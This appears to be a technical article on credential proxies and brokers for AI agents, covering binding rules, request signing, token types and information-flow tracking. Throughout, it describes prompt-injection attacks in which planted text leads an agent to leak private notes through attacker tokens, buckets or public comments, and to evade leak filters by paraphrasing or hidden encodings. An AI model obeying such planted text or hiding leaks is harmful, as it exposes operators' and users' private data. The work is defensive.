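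Docker caches the output of `gh auth token`, so if the developer logs in to `gh` with a less powerful token, the proxy may keep using the old one until the cache expires. With `--refresh on-demand`, Docker runs the command for every use instead. Revoking the old token at GitHub works regardless of the cache, because GitHub then rejects it.

### Limits on requests and spending

An agent can also do harm by repeating an operation it has permission to perform. A thousand comments, each harmless on its own, would bury a project's issues and notify everyone who follows them. Repeated calls to a paid service cost money. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), an analysis of weaknesses in OpenClaw, includes a user's account of an agent that got stuck in a retry loop, with no attacker involved, while the user was asleep.

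Attackers can use stolen API keys to charge their own model calls to the victim's account. Amazon described a campaign that began on 3 October 2026, in which AI agents searched exposed AI applications, including LiteLLM, for API keys. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents tested the keys and pooled them to pay for the model calls that powered further searches.

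Counting requests works well for comments. The operator might allow the example agent 20 comments per session and have the proxy refuse any more until somebody has looked at the log. Model calls vary too widely in cost for this to work well. The buyer of the OpenAI key in the decoy experiment sent only 143 requests in the final day, which would be too few to trigger most rate limits, but they used more than 18 million input tokens, or about 126,000 per request. A limit for a model provider should therefore count tokens or money.

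The proxy gets the exact cost of a model call only from the response. If an agent sends 50 requests at once, all of them may pass the budget check before the first cost arrives. The proxy can prevent this by reserving the maximum possible cost of each request before forwarding it, then returning the unused part to the budget.

A proxy's budget counts only the traffic that goes through the proxy. Someone who has copied the key can spend outside that budget, so the operator also needs a limit at the provider. One simple limit is a prepaid balance that does not refill automatically. The decoy keys cost about $60 in total, because the attackers could not spend more than the accounts contained. The operator should give each agent its own key and balance, since one runaway agent could drain a shared balance and stop all the others.

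### Credentials that the agent brings itself

All these rules govern when the proxy may attach the operator's credential, but an attacker can also give the agent a different credential. Suppose the planted text in issue 42 contains a token for the attacker's own GitHub account and an instruction to save a file with it. The agent sends a passage from a private document to `api.github.com`, with the attacker's token in the `Authorization` header. GitHub stores the passage in the attacker's private repository, where the attacker can read it.

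The request goes to an approved host over a verified connection and uses none of the operator's authority. An operator checking the list of destinations sees only GitHub. The same attack works with any service that stores what its customers send, including a model provider that accepts file uploads. Blocking hosts is therefore a hard way to prevent the attack, because an agent usually has to reach its model provider.

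The remedy is to bind the host to the operator's account, in addition to binding the credential to the host:

For every host the sandbox may contact, the proxy removes any credential that a program in the sandbox supplied. It then attaches the operator's credential if the other rules allow it. The operator can exempt a named host.

Header injection overwrites whatever the agent put in the same header, but some providers accept a credential in more than one place. Cloudflare's example handler sets a header called `x-auth-token` and copies the rest of the request unchanged, so an `Authorization` header from the agent would remain. If that header held an attacker's credential and the provider used it instead of `x-auth-token`, the request would run under the attacker's account. The proxy should remove every header, cookie and query parameter that the provider accepts as a login before adding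 its own credential.

To catch the attacker's token, a proxy that replaces placeholders should also refuse any request to a bound host that contains something other than the placeholder where the credential belongs.

Docker's proxy overwrites the header only on HTTPS requests. It does not strip client-supplied credentials from plain HTTP requests, so an agent could use an outsider's key over plain HTTP with any permitted host that accepts it. Operators can prevent this by blocking port 80, but that breaks tools that still download over HTTP.

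The proxy must also strip credentials from requests to hosts for which it has no stored credential. If the sandbox may contact a file-sharing service anonymously, an agent with the attacker's key can upload to it. Stripping credentials will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, such as a test suite that logs in to a demonstration server with a harmless password. The exception in the rule covers these cases.

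Replacing the attacker's token with the operator's does not make the request safe, because the request may still name a repository that the attacker owns. If that repository is public, anyone with a GitHub account can normally comment on its issues, so the developer's token would work and the private passage would appear there under the developer's name. A path rule for `example-org/docs` prevents this. A fine-grained token also prevents it, because GitHub says such tokens cannot contribute to public repositories where their owner is not a member.

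Some services also accept temporary upload links that contain their own authorisation. An attacker can create such a link for their own storage and plant it in a document, so that the agent sends a file there. The upload needs no login header, so removing headers doesn't prevent it. The proxy can remove the signature from the address if it knows the provider's format, but allowing only paths in the operator's own storage is more reliable.

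## Credentials that carry their own limits

A temporary upload link is useful to an attacker, but its limits can also help an operator. The link typically works for one file and a short time, and the storage provider checks both limits, so someone who copies the link can't use it for anything else.

Most binding rules fail if an attacker breaks into the proxy, but the permissions GitHub attaches to a token still hold. Some credentials contain tighter limits that can tie them to a single request, a key, a service or a task. The receiving service checks these limits too.

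### Amazon's request signatures

A client of Amazon's cloud, AWS, has an access key ID, which identifies it, and a secret access key, which it never sends. The client uses the secret key to sign each request, in a scheme called Signature Version 4 (SigV4). AWS describes the steps:

1. The client arranges the request in a standard form. Protocol Explorer's *AWS SigV4* lists the contents as the method, path, query string, headers, names of the signed headers and a SHA-256 hash of the body.
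2. The client hashes this form and combines the hash with the algorithm's name, the time, and a "credential scope" that contains the date, region and service. The result is the string to sign.
3. It derives a signing key from the secret key.
4. It computes an HMAC of the string to sign and adds the result to the request as the signature.

Tigris Data, a storage company, shows how the signing key comes from a chain of HMACs, in which each result is the key for the next:

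```
kDate     = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
kRegion   = HMAC(kDate, region)
kService  = HMAC(kRegion, service)
kSigning  = HMAC(kService, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(kSigning, string to sign)
```

AWS recomputes the signature, so a thief who copies a signed `GET` request can't turn it into a `DELETE` or change its path. *Amazon Signature Version 4 for API requests* adds that a request must usually arrive within five minutes of its timestamp. Within that time, the thief may be able to resend the same request.

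The chain also limits the damage if the signing key leaks, because that key works for only one date, region and service, and nobody can calculate the secret key from it. An operator could keep the secret key in a vault and give the proxy only the day's signing key for the service the agent needs.

The signature does not always cover the whole request. The client has to sign the `Host` header but can leave out many others. For the storage service S3, AWS also lets the client write `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` in place of the body's hash, in which case the signature does not cover the body. TLS still protects the body on the network, so this matters mainly if a company's own proxy decrypts the traffic, or if somebody copies the signed headers and quickly reuses them with a different body.

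### Why a proxy has to sign the request again

Placeholder replacement cannot work with SigV4. If the agent's software has a placeholder as its secret key, it computes a signature from the placeholder and sends the signature but not the placeholder. The proxy therefore has nothing to replace, and AWS rejects the signature. According to Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin*, the proxy has to remove this signature and sign the request again with the real key. It should make all its other changes first, because changing a signed part afterwards would invalidate the new signature.

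NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes how OpenShell's proxy signs AWS requests. By default, the proxy follows the client's choice about whether to sign the body. Signing a body requires hashing it, and the proxy must store the whole body first, so it refuses signed bodies larger than 10 MiB. It can stream larger uploads if it leaves the body unsigned. Some clients sign an upload in separate chunks, which OpenShell cannot reproduce.

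A valid signature proves that the signer had the key, but not that the operator wanted the request. *AWS SigV4 Proxy*, an open-source tool from AWS Labs, signs incoming requests and forwards them to the host named in the `Host` header. Unless the operator adds another control, any program that can reach the tool can use the operator's authority.

NVIDIA's examples show how much the proxy's rules still matter. The rule for Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, allows only `POST` requests to `/model/*/invoke`. The rule for S3 allows every operation on `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`. The wildcard stands for the name of a bucket, a file container that any AWS customer can create. If the operator's AWS permissions cover all buckets, planted text can get the agent to upload private files to an attacker's bucket, even though the attacker doesn't learn the key. The rule should name the operator's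 own bucket.

### Tokens tied to a key

OAuth access tokens are normally bearer credentials. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF defined in RFC 9449 in 2023, makes a token useless without a particular cryptographic key.

The client creates a key pair and proves that it has the private key when it requests a token. The authorization server, which issues the token, ties it to the public key. With each later request, the client sends the token and a newly signed proof containing fields like these:

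```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.example.com/repos/docs/issues/42/comments",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "jti": "<unique ID>",
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

The first two fields give the method and the address. The others contain the time, an ID that lets the service reject a repeated proof, and a hash that ties the proof to one token. The service checks that the proof matches the request and was signed with the key tied to the token, so someone who steals only the token cannot make a valid proof.

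DPoP covers less of the request than SigV4:

| Part of the request | SigV4 | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| Method, host and path | Covered | Covered |
| Query string | Covered | Not covered |
| Headers | Those the client signs | Only the access token, through its hash |
| Body | Covered, unless the client chooses otherwise | Not covered |
| Time limit | Usually five minutes | Set by the service |

Leaving the body out of the proof matters most for services that receive every operation at one address. With a GraphQL API, a proof for reading an issue has the same method and address as a proof for deleting one. Someone who intercepted the request could replace the body and still use the proof, if their version reached the server before the original.

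It is safer for the proxy to hold both the private key and the token, and make the proofs itself, than to keep the key in the sandbox. There, a hostile package can steal the key along with the token, and planted text can get the agent to sign whatever the attacker wants. If the proxy holds both, a token that leaks from its logs is useless without the key, but the proxy still has to decide which requests should get a proof.

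### Tokens for one service

One authorization server may issue tokens for many services. If all of them accept the same token, a malicious service that receives it can use it at the others. RFC 8707, published in 2020, lets the client specify the intended service when it requests a token:

```
resource=https://issues.example.com
```

The authorization server can then issue a token for that service alone, usually by writing the service's name into a field called `aud`, for audience. Other services should reject the token. This restriction resembles the proxy's destination rule, but it still applies after the token has left the proxy.

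The protection fails if the authorization server ignores the `resource` parameter or the service doesn't check the token's audience. Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to name the intended server and servers to reject tokens that weren't issued for them.

An audience limit does not restrict who can send the token or what they can do with it. Anyone holding a token with `api.github.com` as its audience could still use it to delete a repository there, so this limit alone would not stop the agent that comments on issues from deleting one.

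### Macaroons

With an ordinary token, the holder usually has to ask the provider for a narrower one. A macaroon lets the holder narrow it without contacting anyone. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published the design in 2014. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The provider starts the signature with a root key *K* that only it knows, and each caveat extends the chain:

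*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *identifier*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *caveat*ᵢ)

GitHub does not accept macaroons, but suppose it did. The developer could take a broad one with the signature *s*₀ and add two caveats for the example agent:

```
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = example-org/docs")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = create-comment")
```

The new macaroon contains the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not the earlier signatures. GitHub would start from *K*, recompute the chain, compare the result with *s*₂ and check that the request satisfies both caveats. An attacker who wanted to remove the second caveat would need *s*₁, which they cannot calculate from *s*₂. They could add a third caveat, but that would only restrict the macaroon further.

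A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. For example, a macaroon could allow a deletion only if the request includes a second macaroon from an approval system, showing that a person agreed to the deletion.

The proxy could add caveats for each session or request. But if it stored the broad macaroon, an attacker who broke in would get it, so the operator should narrow the macaroon before giving it to the proxy. The provider also has to understand every caveat and refuse the request if it doesn't. A macaroon without a caveat that identifies the sender is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies the example agent's macaroon could post comments until it expires.

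Few large providers accept macaroons from their customers. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, does use them as upload tokens.

### Fly.io's sealed secrets

Most providers accept only ordinary tokens, which cannot carry such conditions. The hosting company Fly.io built a proxy called Tokenizer that encrypts a token together with the conditions for its use. *Tokenized Tokens*, a post on the company's blog, explains that its engineers wanted their main application to use other companies' tokens without being able to read them. The application uses the Rails web framework, which they considered the part of their system most exposed to a serious vulnerability.

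Tokenizer has a key pair. Anyone can encrypt a secret with the public key, but only Tokenizer has the private key to decrypt it. *Tokenizer* (2023), the project's documentation, describes what goes into the encrypted package. For a GitHub token, it could contain:

```
secret = {
  inject_processor: { token: "<GitHub token>",
                      dst: "Authorization", fmt: "Bearer %s" },
  bearer_auth:      { digest: "<hash of a client password>" },
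  allowed_hosts:    ["api.github.com"]
}
```

The application keeps the encrypted package in its own database. To call GitHub, it sends the request through Tokenizer, with the package in one header and the client password in another. Tokenizer decrypts the package, checks the password and the host, and writes the token into the specified header.

The host list is optional. Without it, an attacker who controlled the application could send the package through Tokenizer to their own server and read the token there. An attacker can't add a host to an existing list, because that would require decrypting the package. A similar design would have prevented the Docker flaw, in which an updated kit could supply new destinations for an old key.

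Only Tokenizer enforces these conditions. GitHub receives an ordinary token without the host list, so someone who stole Tokenizer's private key and the packages could ignore the list. The 2023 documentation also describes no condition on the request's method or path, so an attacker who controlled the application could use the token for any operation that GitHub permits.

An unofficial May 2026 copy of later *Tokenizer* documentation describes two improvements. The operator can tie a package to one Fly.io machine, so a copy does not work elsewhere. Tokenizer can also hold the private key of a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity and permissions. It exchanges the key for a token that lasts an hour, encrypts the token for use only at `api.github.com`, and returns the encrypted token to the application.

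### Should the agent hold a credential?

Tokenizer hides even short-lived tokens from the application, whereas *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) recommends giving the agent such a token in most cases. CB4A is an individual Internet-Draft, which Hartman submitted to the IETF himself, and is not a standard. Version 00 is dated 29 March 2026 and expired on 30 September, with no sign of a successor.

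Hartman sets out three models:

| Model | What the agent receives | Main weakness | Hartman's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxy gateway | No real credential | Adds delay, and a failure stops every request | Use as a fallback |
| B: token minting | A short-lived token with narrow permissions | The agent holds a real credential until it expires | Use first |
| C: credential wrapping | The long-lived credential, which the broker later revokes | It keeps working if revocation fails | Use only for older services |

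Under Model B, a broker would keep a GitHub App's private key and use it to get a token limited to `example-org/docs`. The agent would call GitHub directly with that token, which avoids sending all its traffic through a proxy that could become slow with thousands of agents.

Hartman wants tokens to last for seconds or minutes, but providers often set longer minimums. GitHub App tokens last an hour unless someone revokes them. In Hartman's example of an agent that reads monitoring data, the AWS token expires after 60 seconds, but tokens from `AssumeRole`, the AWS function he proposes for creating them, last at least 15 minutes. The broker would need to add a policy that denies access after the first minute.

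Posta argues for the reverse order, with Model A first. A short-lived token is still a bearer credential unless the provider ties it to a key, as DPoP does. The authorization server has to issue a key-bound token, and the receiving service has to check on every request that the sender holds the key. According to Posta, GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and the great majority of OAuth tokens from online services have no such check. A proxy works with all of them because it needs nothing new from the provider.

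Posta has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his company's product, Solo Enterprise for agentgateway, implements Model A. But his argument about DPoP depends on what providers support, which operators can check for themselves.

Hartman's own requirements, followed strictly, would also put the GitHub agent behind a proxy. His security section says that brokers must use DPoP to prevent replay, and he specifies a proxy for services that don't support it. However, he also describes a minimum version of CB4A that issues tokens without DPoP, so his document is inconsistent about whether the agent needs a proxy.

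A proxy's strongest advantage is that it can check each request. If the agent calls GitHub directly with a token that can write issues, the broker cannot stop it from closing issues or editing their text. A proxy can allow comments and refuse the rest. Model B makes more sense when the provider's permissions match the task exactly and the agent moves a lot of data, for example when it only reads files from one storage bucket.

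Operators can also combine the models by giving the short-lived token to the proxy. OpenShell can obtain temporary AWS credentials, replace them as they expire, and sign the agent's requests without putting the credentials in the sandbox. For the agent that comments on issues, the operator could give the proxy a one-hour GitHub App token that covers only issues in `example-org/docs`. The proxy's rules would limit a misled agent to listing issues and posting comments. Someone who stole the token from the proxy could edit that repository's issues for at most an hour.

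Newer ways of issuing tokens do not remove the need to store them. With ID-JAG, one such method, a company's identity provider confirms the user's identity and the online service issues a token under the administrator's policy, without a consent screen. Posta notes that few providers accept ID-JAG yet, and that the proxy must still store the resulting token between requests. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), another individual draft, also keeps OAuth tokens away from agents and uses existing token formats.

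### What the LiteLLM attackers took

Both designs concentrate credentials in one place. Posta's proxy stores users' tokens, and Hartman's broker needs long-lived credentials to create the short-lived ones. Hartman rates a break-in at the component that delivers credentials as critical, the highest rating in his threat model, and cites the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 as an example. In that attack the software itself was malicious, whereas the 2024 base-URL flaw let callers extract a key from a genuine copy of LiteLLM.

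*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to the company's build system. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. One step ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious scanner read the passwords.

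On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched each machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain LiteLLM did not own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports the code also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

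LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine and received the first malware report only after 79 minutes. The download count can exceed the number of victims because automated builds can download the same package many times.

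Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI says how many credentials the attackers obtained. Their reports do not confirm Hartman's estimate of 500,000 corporate identities or his draft's figure of more than 300 GB of compressed credentials. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that every credential on a machine that installed a malicious version has leaked.

These reports only partly support Hartman's use of the case. The malicious code took whatever it found on each machine, which could be a developer's laptop that had never run the gateway. The reports do not describe a theft from one central store of customers' keys, and LiteLLM says its hosted service and official Docker image were unaffected. Concentrating keys in the gateway would still have made the damage worse for a company that ran it from a malicious package, because such a gateway may hold keys for many model providers.

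The attack also shows why an operator should not rely on the proxy's rules alone. The same program enforces the rules and handles the keys, so a malicious version could ignore all the rules, but limits that the provider checks would still apply.

Operators can make such an attack less likely by choosing an exact version of the proxy, checking its hash and waiting before they install a new release. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. The three-day delay that PyPI gives as an example would have avoided both malicious versions. Urgent security fixes need an exception.

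### Protecting the proxy's store

In Hartman's divided broker, one part decides on requests but has no access to credentials, and another delivers credentials only with the first part's signed approval.

An attacker who breaks into the deciding part cannot read the stored credentials, but one who also controls an agent can have it request a token, approve the request, and get the token from the delivering part. An attacker inside the delivering part can skip the signature check and directly read any credentials the vault's access rules allow. Hartman tells implementers to erase each credential from memory after creating a token, but acknowledges that the credential has to be in memory briefly.

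The part that decides on requests must also ignore the agent's stated reason for access. Hartman says that this removes the risk if implementers follow the specification. But a person reviewing a riskier request sees that reason on the approval screen, so the reason needs the same warning label as an agent's explanation for a rule it proposes.

Posta's remedy is to encrypt the stored tokens so that the component that stores them cannot decrypt them alone. Data keys encrypt the tokens, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The master key stays in a separate key management service, and a separate broker must authorise each use of it to decrypt a data key.

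A thief who copies the token database gets only encrypted text. An attacker who controls the running gateway can still read tokens as it uses them, and can ask the broker to unlock others. The broker needs evidence that the gateway cannot forge. For example, before unlocking Alice's GitHub token, it could require a recent login statement signed by the company's identity provider. Posta acknowledges that his design can still leak in places.

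Tokenizer divides the store more simply, with the application keeping the encrypted packages and Tokenizer keeping the private key. A thief needs both to recover all the tokens. Because one private key opens every package, someone who steals it can decrypt any package they find without another service's permission.

Operators also need a way to detect theft. Hartman suggests adding fake credentials to the store. No legitimate program should use them, so any attempt to do so triggers an alarm. He also recommends comparing the provider's logs with the proxy's. If GitHub records a comment from the agent's account and the proxy has no matching request, somebody else may have the token.

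## A complete binding rule and what it still permits

Each binding limits one property of a request, and an operator needs all of them at once. Combining them takes care, because limits that are each correct can still form a faulty rule.

### One entry for each permitted use

The complete rule is a list of entries with six fields each:

(*credential*, *caller*, *destination*, *operation*, *position*, *period*)

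The proxy attaches a credential only if a single operator-approved entry matches the request in every field. It refuses all other requests or forwards them without a credential.

The agent that comments on issues needs two entries. This one lets it post comments:

```
credential   github-docs
caller       sandbox docs-agent, started by the developer
destination  https://api.github.com:443
operation    POST /repos/example-org/docs/issues/<number>/comments
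position     Authorization header, once
period       this session, at most 20 comments
```

The other entry allows `GET` requests to `/repos/example-org/docs/issues` and is the same in its other fields, apart from the limit on comments.

Some designs instead keep a separate list for each field. Suppose the agent also has to look up payments. The operator wants it to read and write on GitHub with a GitHub key, and only to read from a payments service with a payments key. The lists would contain two credentials, two hosts and two methods. Every item is correct, but a proxy that checks each list separately allows all eight combinations:

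| Credential | Host | `GET` | `POST` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub key | GitHub | Intended | Intended |
| GitHub key | Payments service | Key goes to the wrong host | Key goes to the wrong host |
| Payments key | GitHub | Key goes to the wrong host | Key goes to the wrong host |
| Payments key | Payments service | Intended | Agent can make a payment |

The number of wrong pairings grows quickly with the number of services. With ten services that each have one key and one host, separate lists allow 100 pairings of key and host, and 90 of them are wrong.

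A rule in fnox names one secret and one domain, so it can't send a key to another service's host. But it lists methods and paths separately, and allows any listed method on any listed path. If an operator put both of the agent's methods and both of its paths into one rule, the agent could also send a `POST` to `/repos/example-org/docs/issues`, which opens a new issue. Two rules, each with one method and one path, prevent this.

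*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an authorisation system for chains of agents. Its basic form has the same weakness because it lists permitted resources and permitted types of action separately. An optional map fixes this by listing the resources allowed for each type of action.

### The order of the checks

The proxy can apply the complete rule with a procedure like this:

```
handle(connection, request):
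    caller  = identify(connection)
    request = normalise(request)             # refuse if ambiguous
    request = strip_client_logins(request)
    matches = entries that fit the caller, request and time
    if there is not exactly one match:
        log the refusal and return an error
    entry   = the match
    secret  = fetch(entry.credential)
    server  = connect(entry.destination)     # verify address and certificate
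    log the decision
    reply   = server.send(inject(request, entry.position, secret))
    reply   = mask(reply, secret)
    log the outcome
    return reply                             # including any redirect
```

The proxy identifies the caller from the connection before it reads anything the agent wrote. It normalises the request before matching so that it checks the same request it later sends.

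The proxy strips logins from a request before matching it because some proxies forward requests that match no entry. If it stripped them after matching, an unmatched request could go out with someone else's key. A proxy that uses placeholders has to record which placeholder it found, and where, before removing it, because it needs both to choose an entry.

The procedure requires exactly one entry to match the request, because if two matched but named different credentials, the proxy would have to choose one arbitrarily. The proxy can detect most such overlaps when it loads the rules and report them for the operator to resolve.

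The proxy fetches the secret only after a request matches, so a refused request never loads the secret into the proxy's memory or makes the host run a command such as `gh auth token`. The proxy then verifies the server before injecting the secret, because it can't take the secret back once it's sent. If the server replies with a redirect, the proxy passes the redirect to the agent, and the agent's next request starts again at the first line.

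The proxy must write a log entry before it sends the request. Otherwise, a crash could leave a new comment on GitHub with no record of it. Muruaga's gateway refuses an action if it cannot reach the log. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Somebody could still delete the newest entries and leave a shorter but valid chain, so Muruaga advises periodically publishing the latest hash elsewhere. The log must not expose secrets either. fnox records the request's method, domain and path, along with the secret's name, but no headers, bodies or secret values.

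### Refusing or forwarding without a credential

If a host has an entry, the proxy should refuse requests to it that don't match, rather than forward them without the token. GitHub answers an anonymous request for a private repository with "not found", so the agent might conclude that the repository doesn't exist. Forwarding a `POST` also delivers its body, even if GitHub then rejects the request.

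Forwarding is more useful for hosts without an entry, such as a documentation site, if the operator lets the agent read them. The proxy still has to decrypt that traffic to strip logins from it. In permissive mode, fnox tunnels unmatched traffic without inspecting it, so an attacker's key would get through too. fnox recommends its default strict mode for agents.

A refusal should tell the agent what went wrong. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules on the tool's name and arguments. When the system blocks a call, it returns an explanation so that the agent can continue the user's task in another way. *APPA* (2026), which describes a system that controls the flow of information through agents, gives some evidence that this matters. Without the plans that help it recover from a blocked action, its agent completed fewer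 tasks, only 35.0% of those in one benchmark. No attacks succeeded with or without the plans, so removing them did not improve security.

### Eight requests from the example agent

Suppose `example-org/docs` is public and the agent's sandbox also contains the team's unpublished design notes. The proxy has the two entries for the agent and refuses any request that matches neither.

| | Request | Result | What decides it |
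|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GET` the issue list | Passes with the token | Matches the reading entry |
| 2 | `POST` "The broken link now works." to issue 42 | Passes with the token | Matches the comment entry |
| 3 | `DELETE` the repository | Refused | Operation |
| 4 | `POST` a comment in `example-org/website` | Refused | Operation, because the path differs |
| 5 | `POST` to the path of request 2 on `api.github.example` | Refused | Destination |
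| 6 | `GET` the issue list, but the reply redirects to another host | Agent receives the redirect, and the proxy refuses its next request | Destination |
| 7 | Request 2 with a stranger's token in the `Authorization` header | Passes, but with the operator's token | Stripping of client logins |
| 8 | Request 2 with a passage from the design notes as its text | Passes with the token | Matches the comment entry |

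A proxy that expects a placeholder would refuse request 7. In either case, the stranger's account receives nothing.

Request 8 publishes private information even though it comes from the right sandbox, reaches the right server, and uses the right token for an operation the agent needs.

### Testing a deployment

An operator can use requests 3 to 7 as tests, but each needs a matching request that should succeed, as in the Corvic study. These pairs test each field of the rule, changing only that field between the two requests:

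| Field | Should use the credential | Should not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Comment with the agent's placeholder | Comment with the placeholder for another stored credential |
| Caller | Comment from `docs-agent` | The same comment from another sandbox |
| Destination | Issue list from `api.github.com` | The same request to the operator's own test server |
| Operation | Comment on an issue | Deletion of a disposable repository |
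| Position | Placeholder in the `Authorization` header | Placeholder in the comment's text |
| Period | Comment during the session | The same comment after the entry expires |

Redirects need a separate pair of tests. The operator can create an entry for a test server, then have that server redirect one request to another path on the same server that the entry permits, and a second request to a different server that has no entry.

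A test can pass for the wrong reason. If the token covers only issues, GitHub will refuse the deletion even when the proxy wrongly attaches the token. The operator should therefore run this test with a token that can delete the disposable repository. The operator should also take the results from the receiving end, such as the test server's log, because a program in the sandbox can't see which headers the proxy added.

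Before sending anything, the operator can check the rules for mistakes by running `fnox proxy rules`, which lists the rules in effect without fetching any secrets. Kenney and colleagues recommend that ongoing tests also cover error paths, retries and handoffs between agents. Operators should repeat the tests after each update. They should also include a test in which they approve a kit, change its destination and start it again, because the Docker Sandboxes flaw appeared only after such a change.

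### Why the proxy cannot recognise the eighth request

As with a deletion, the proxy can receive identical requests for a comment the developer asked for and one a stranger planted, so it has to treat them the same way.

A filter could search comments for text from the design notes and catch a direct copy. As with response masking, though, the agent could evade it by paraphrasing the text, translating it or spelling it out in the first letters of a list.

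A stricter operation, such as a typed tool that lets the agent choose only from ten fixed replies, could reduce the leak. Each choice can still convey log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to someone who knows the code. Twenty comments could therefore reveal about 66 bits, or roughly eight characters, which is enough for a short password but not for the design notes. The choice of issue could add more. The agent could also no longer answer questions that nobody had anticipated.

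To do better, a defence needs information about where the comment's text came from.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tracks data inside the agent's software. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

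For the agent that comments on issues, the program might look like this:

```
issue = read_issue(42)                   # anyone may read this
notes = read_file("design-notes.md")     # only the team may read this
reply = ask_second_model("Answer the issue", issue, notes)
post_comment(42, reply)                  # anyone could read the result
```

The reply depends on the design notes, so only the team may read it, and the policy blocks posting it on a public issue. Planted text in the issue can affect the reply's wording, but it can't add a line to the program, because the planner never reads the issue. If the developer's request doesn't call for the design notes, the program doesn't need to open them.

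The proxy can't do this by itself, because the tags are gone by the time the comment reaches it. The interpreter has to enforce the policy, or send the tags to the proxy over a channel that programs in the sandbox can't use.

Tags on sources help less against a misleading comment that contains no private data. A useful reply almost always depends on what a stranger wrote in the issue, so a policy that kept strangers' text from influencing public comments would block nearly everything the agent is supposed to do.

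Tracking can also miss a flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a program could leak a bank balance past CaMeL's checks. In simplified form, the program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so `rich` stays public even though its value reveals something about the balance. The program can then send an email that depends on `rich`. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its tracking rules correct with a proof-checking program.

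A simpler method is to keep a history of each session and forbid certain combinations of actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes such a "toxic flow" rule, which blocks an email if both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. The rule stopped the attack in all five trials and allowed a harmless email in all five, but five trials are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

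Muruaga's system also forbids combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. Longer forbidden sequences catch an agent that first copies the document to another file. Of the 544 data-theft attempts in the InjecAgent benchmark, the full list of forbidden pairs stopped all of them, but with one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. The system's history of actions covers only one session, so an attacker can have the agent save the data in one session and publish it in the next. The system also lifts a restriction if the user's declared task explicitly requires both actions. An agent assigned to read the design notes and comment in public would need such an exception, and the rule would then not stop request 8.

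### Approving the text of a comment

A person can catch some of what automatic rules miss. Kenney and colleagues advise requiring human approval for actions such as transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, privilege changes and bulk exports. A public comment counts as publication, and a developer could realistically read each one at 20 per session.

Muruaga proposes a score to decide which actions need approval:

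*impact* = *w*₁ × *irreversibility* + *w*₂ × *reach* + *w*₃ × *sensitivity*

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the weights and a threshold. A comment on a public issue should score high on irreversibility because, even if the developer deletes it, GitHub may already have emailed it to everyone who follows the issue.

An action above the threshold needs an approval that works once and only for the exact action, parameters and session. If the agent changes a word of the comment after the developer approves it, the approval no longer applies. The approval screen should show the raw text, because a formatted preview can hide a markup comment or a link's real address. The reviewer also has to recognise the private passage, which is difficult if somebody else wrote the design notes or the agent has paraphrased them.

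### Separating the agents that read from those that publish

The agent that comments on issues doesn't need the design notes, so the simplest remedy is to leave them out of its sandbox. With no other route to private data, it has nothing private to publish. If a larger task requires both reading the notes and commenting on issues, the operator can split it between two agents, as with the public and private repositories, and control what passes between them.

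Protecting each agent separately is not enough to protect a system of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, and the records contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the records as untrusted, but it included a summary of them in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and emailed the data to the outsider as well as messaging Julie.

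Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel, and the data keeps its tags when it moves to another agent. The separate channels keep the second agent from treating planted text as instructions. To keep the design notes private, the system also needs a policy that checks the tags before publication, or a person who reviews what passes between the agents.

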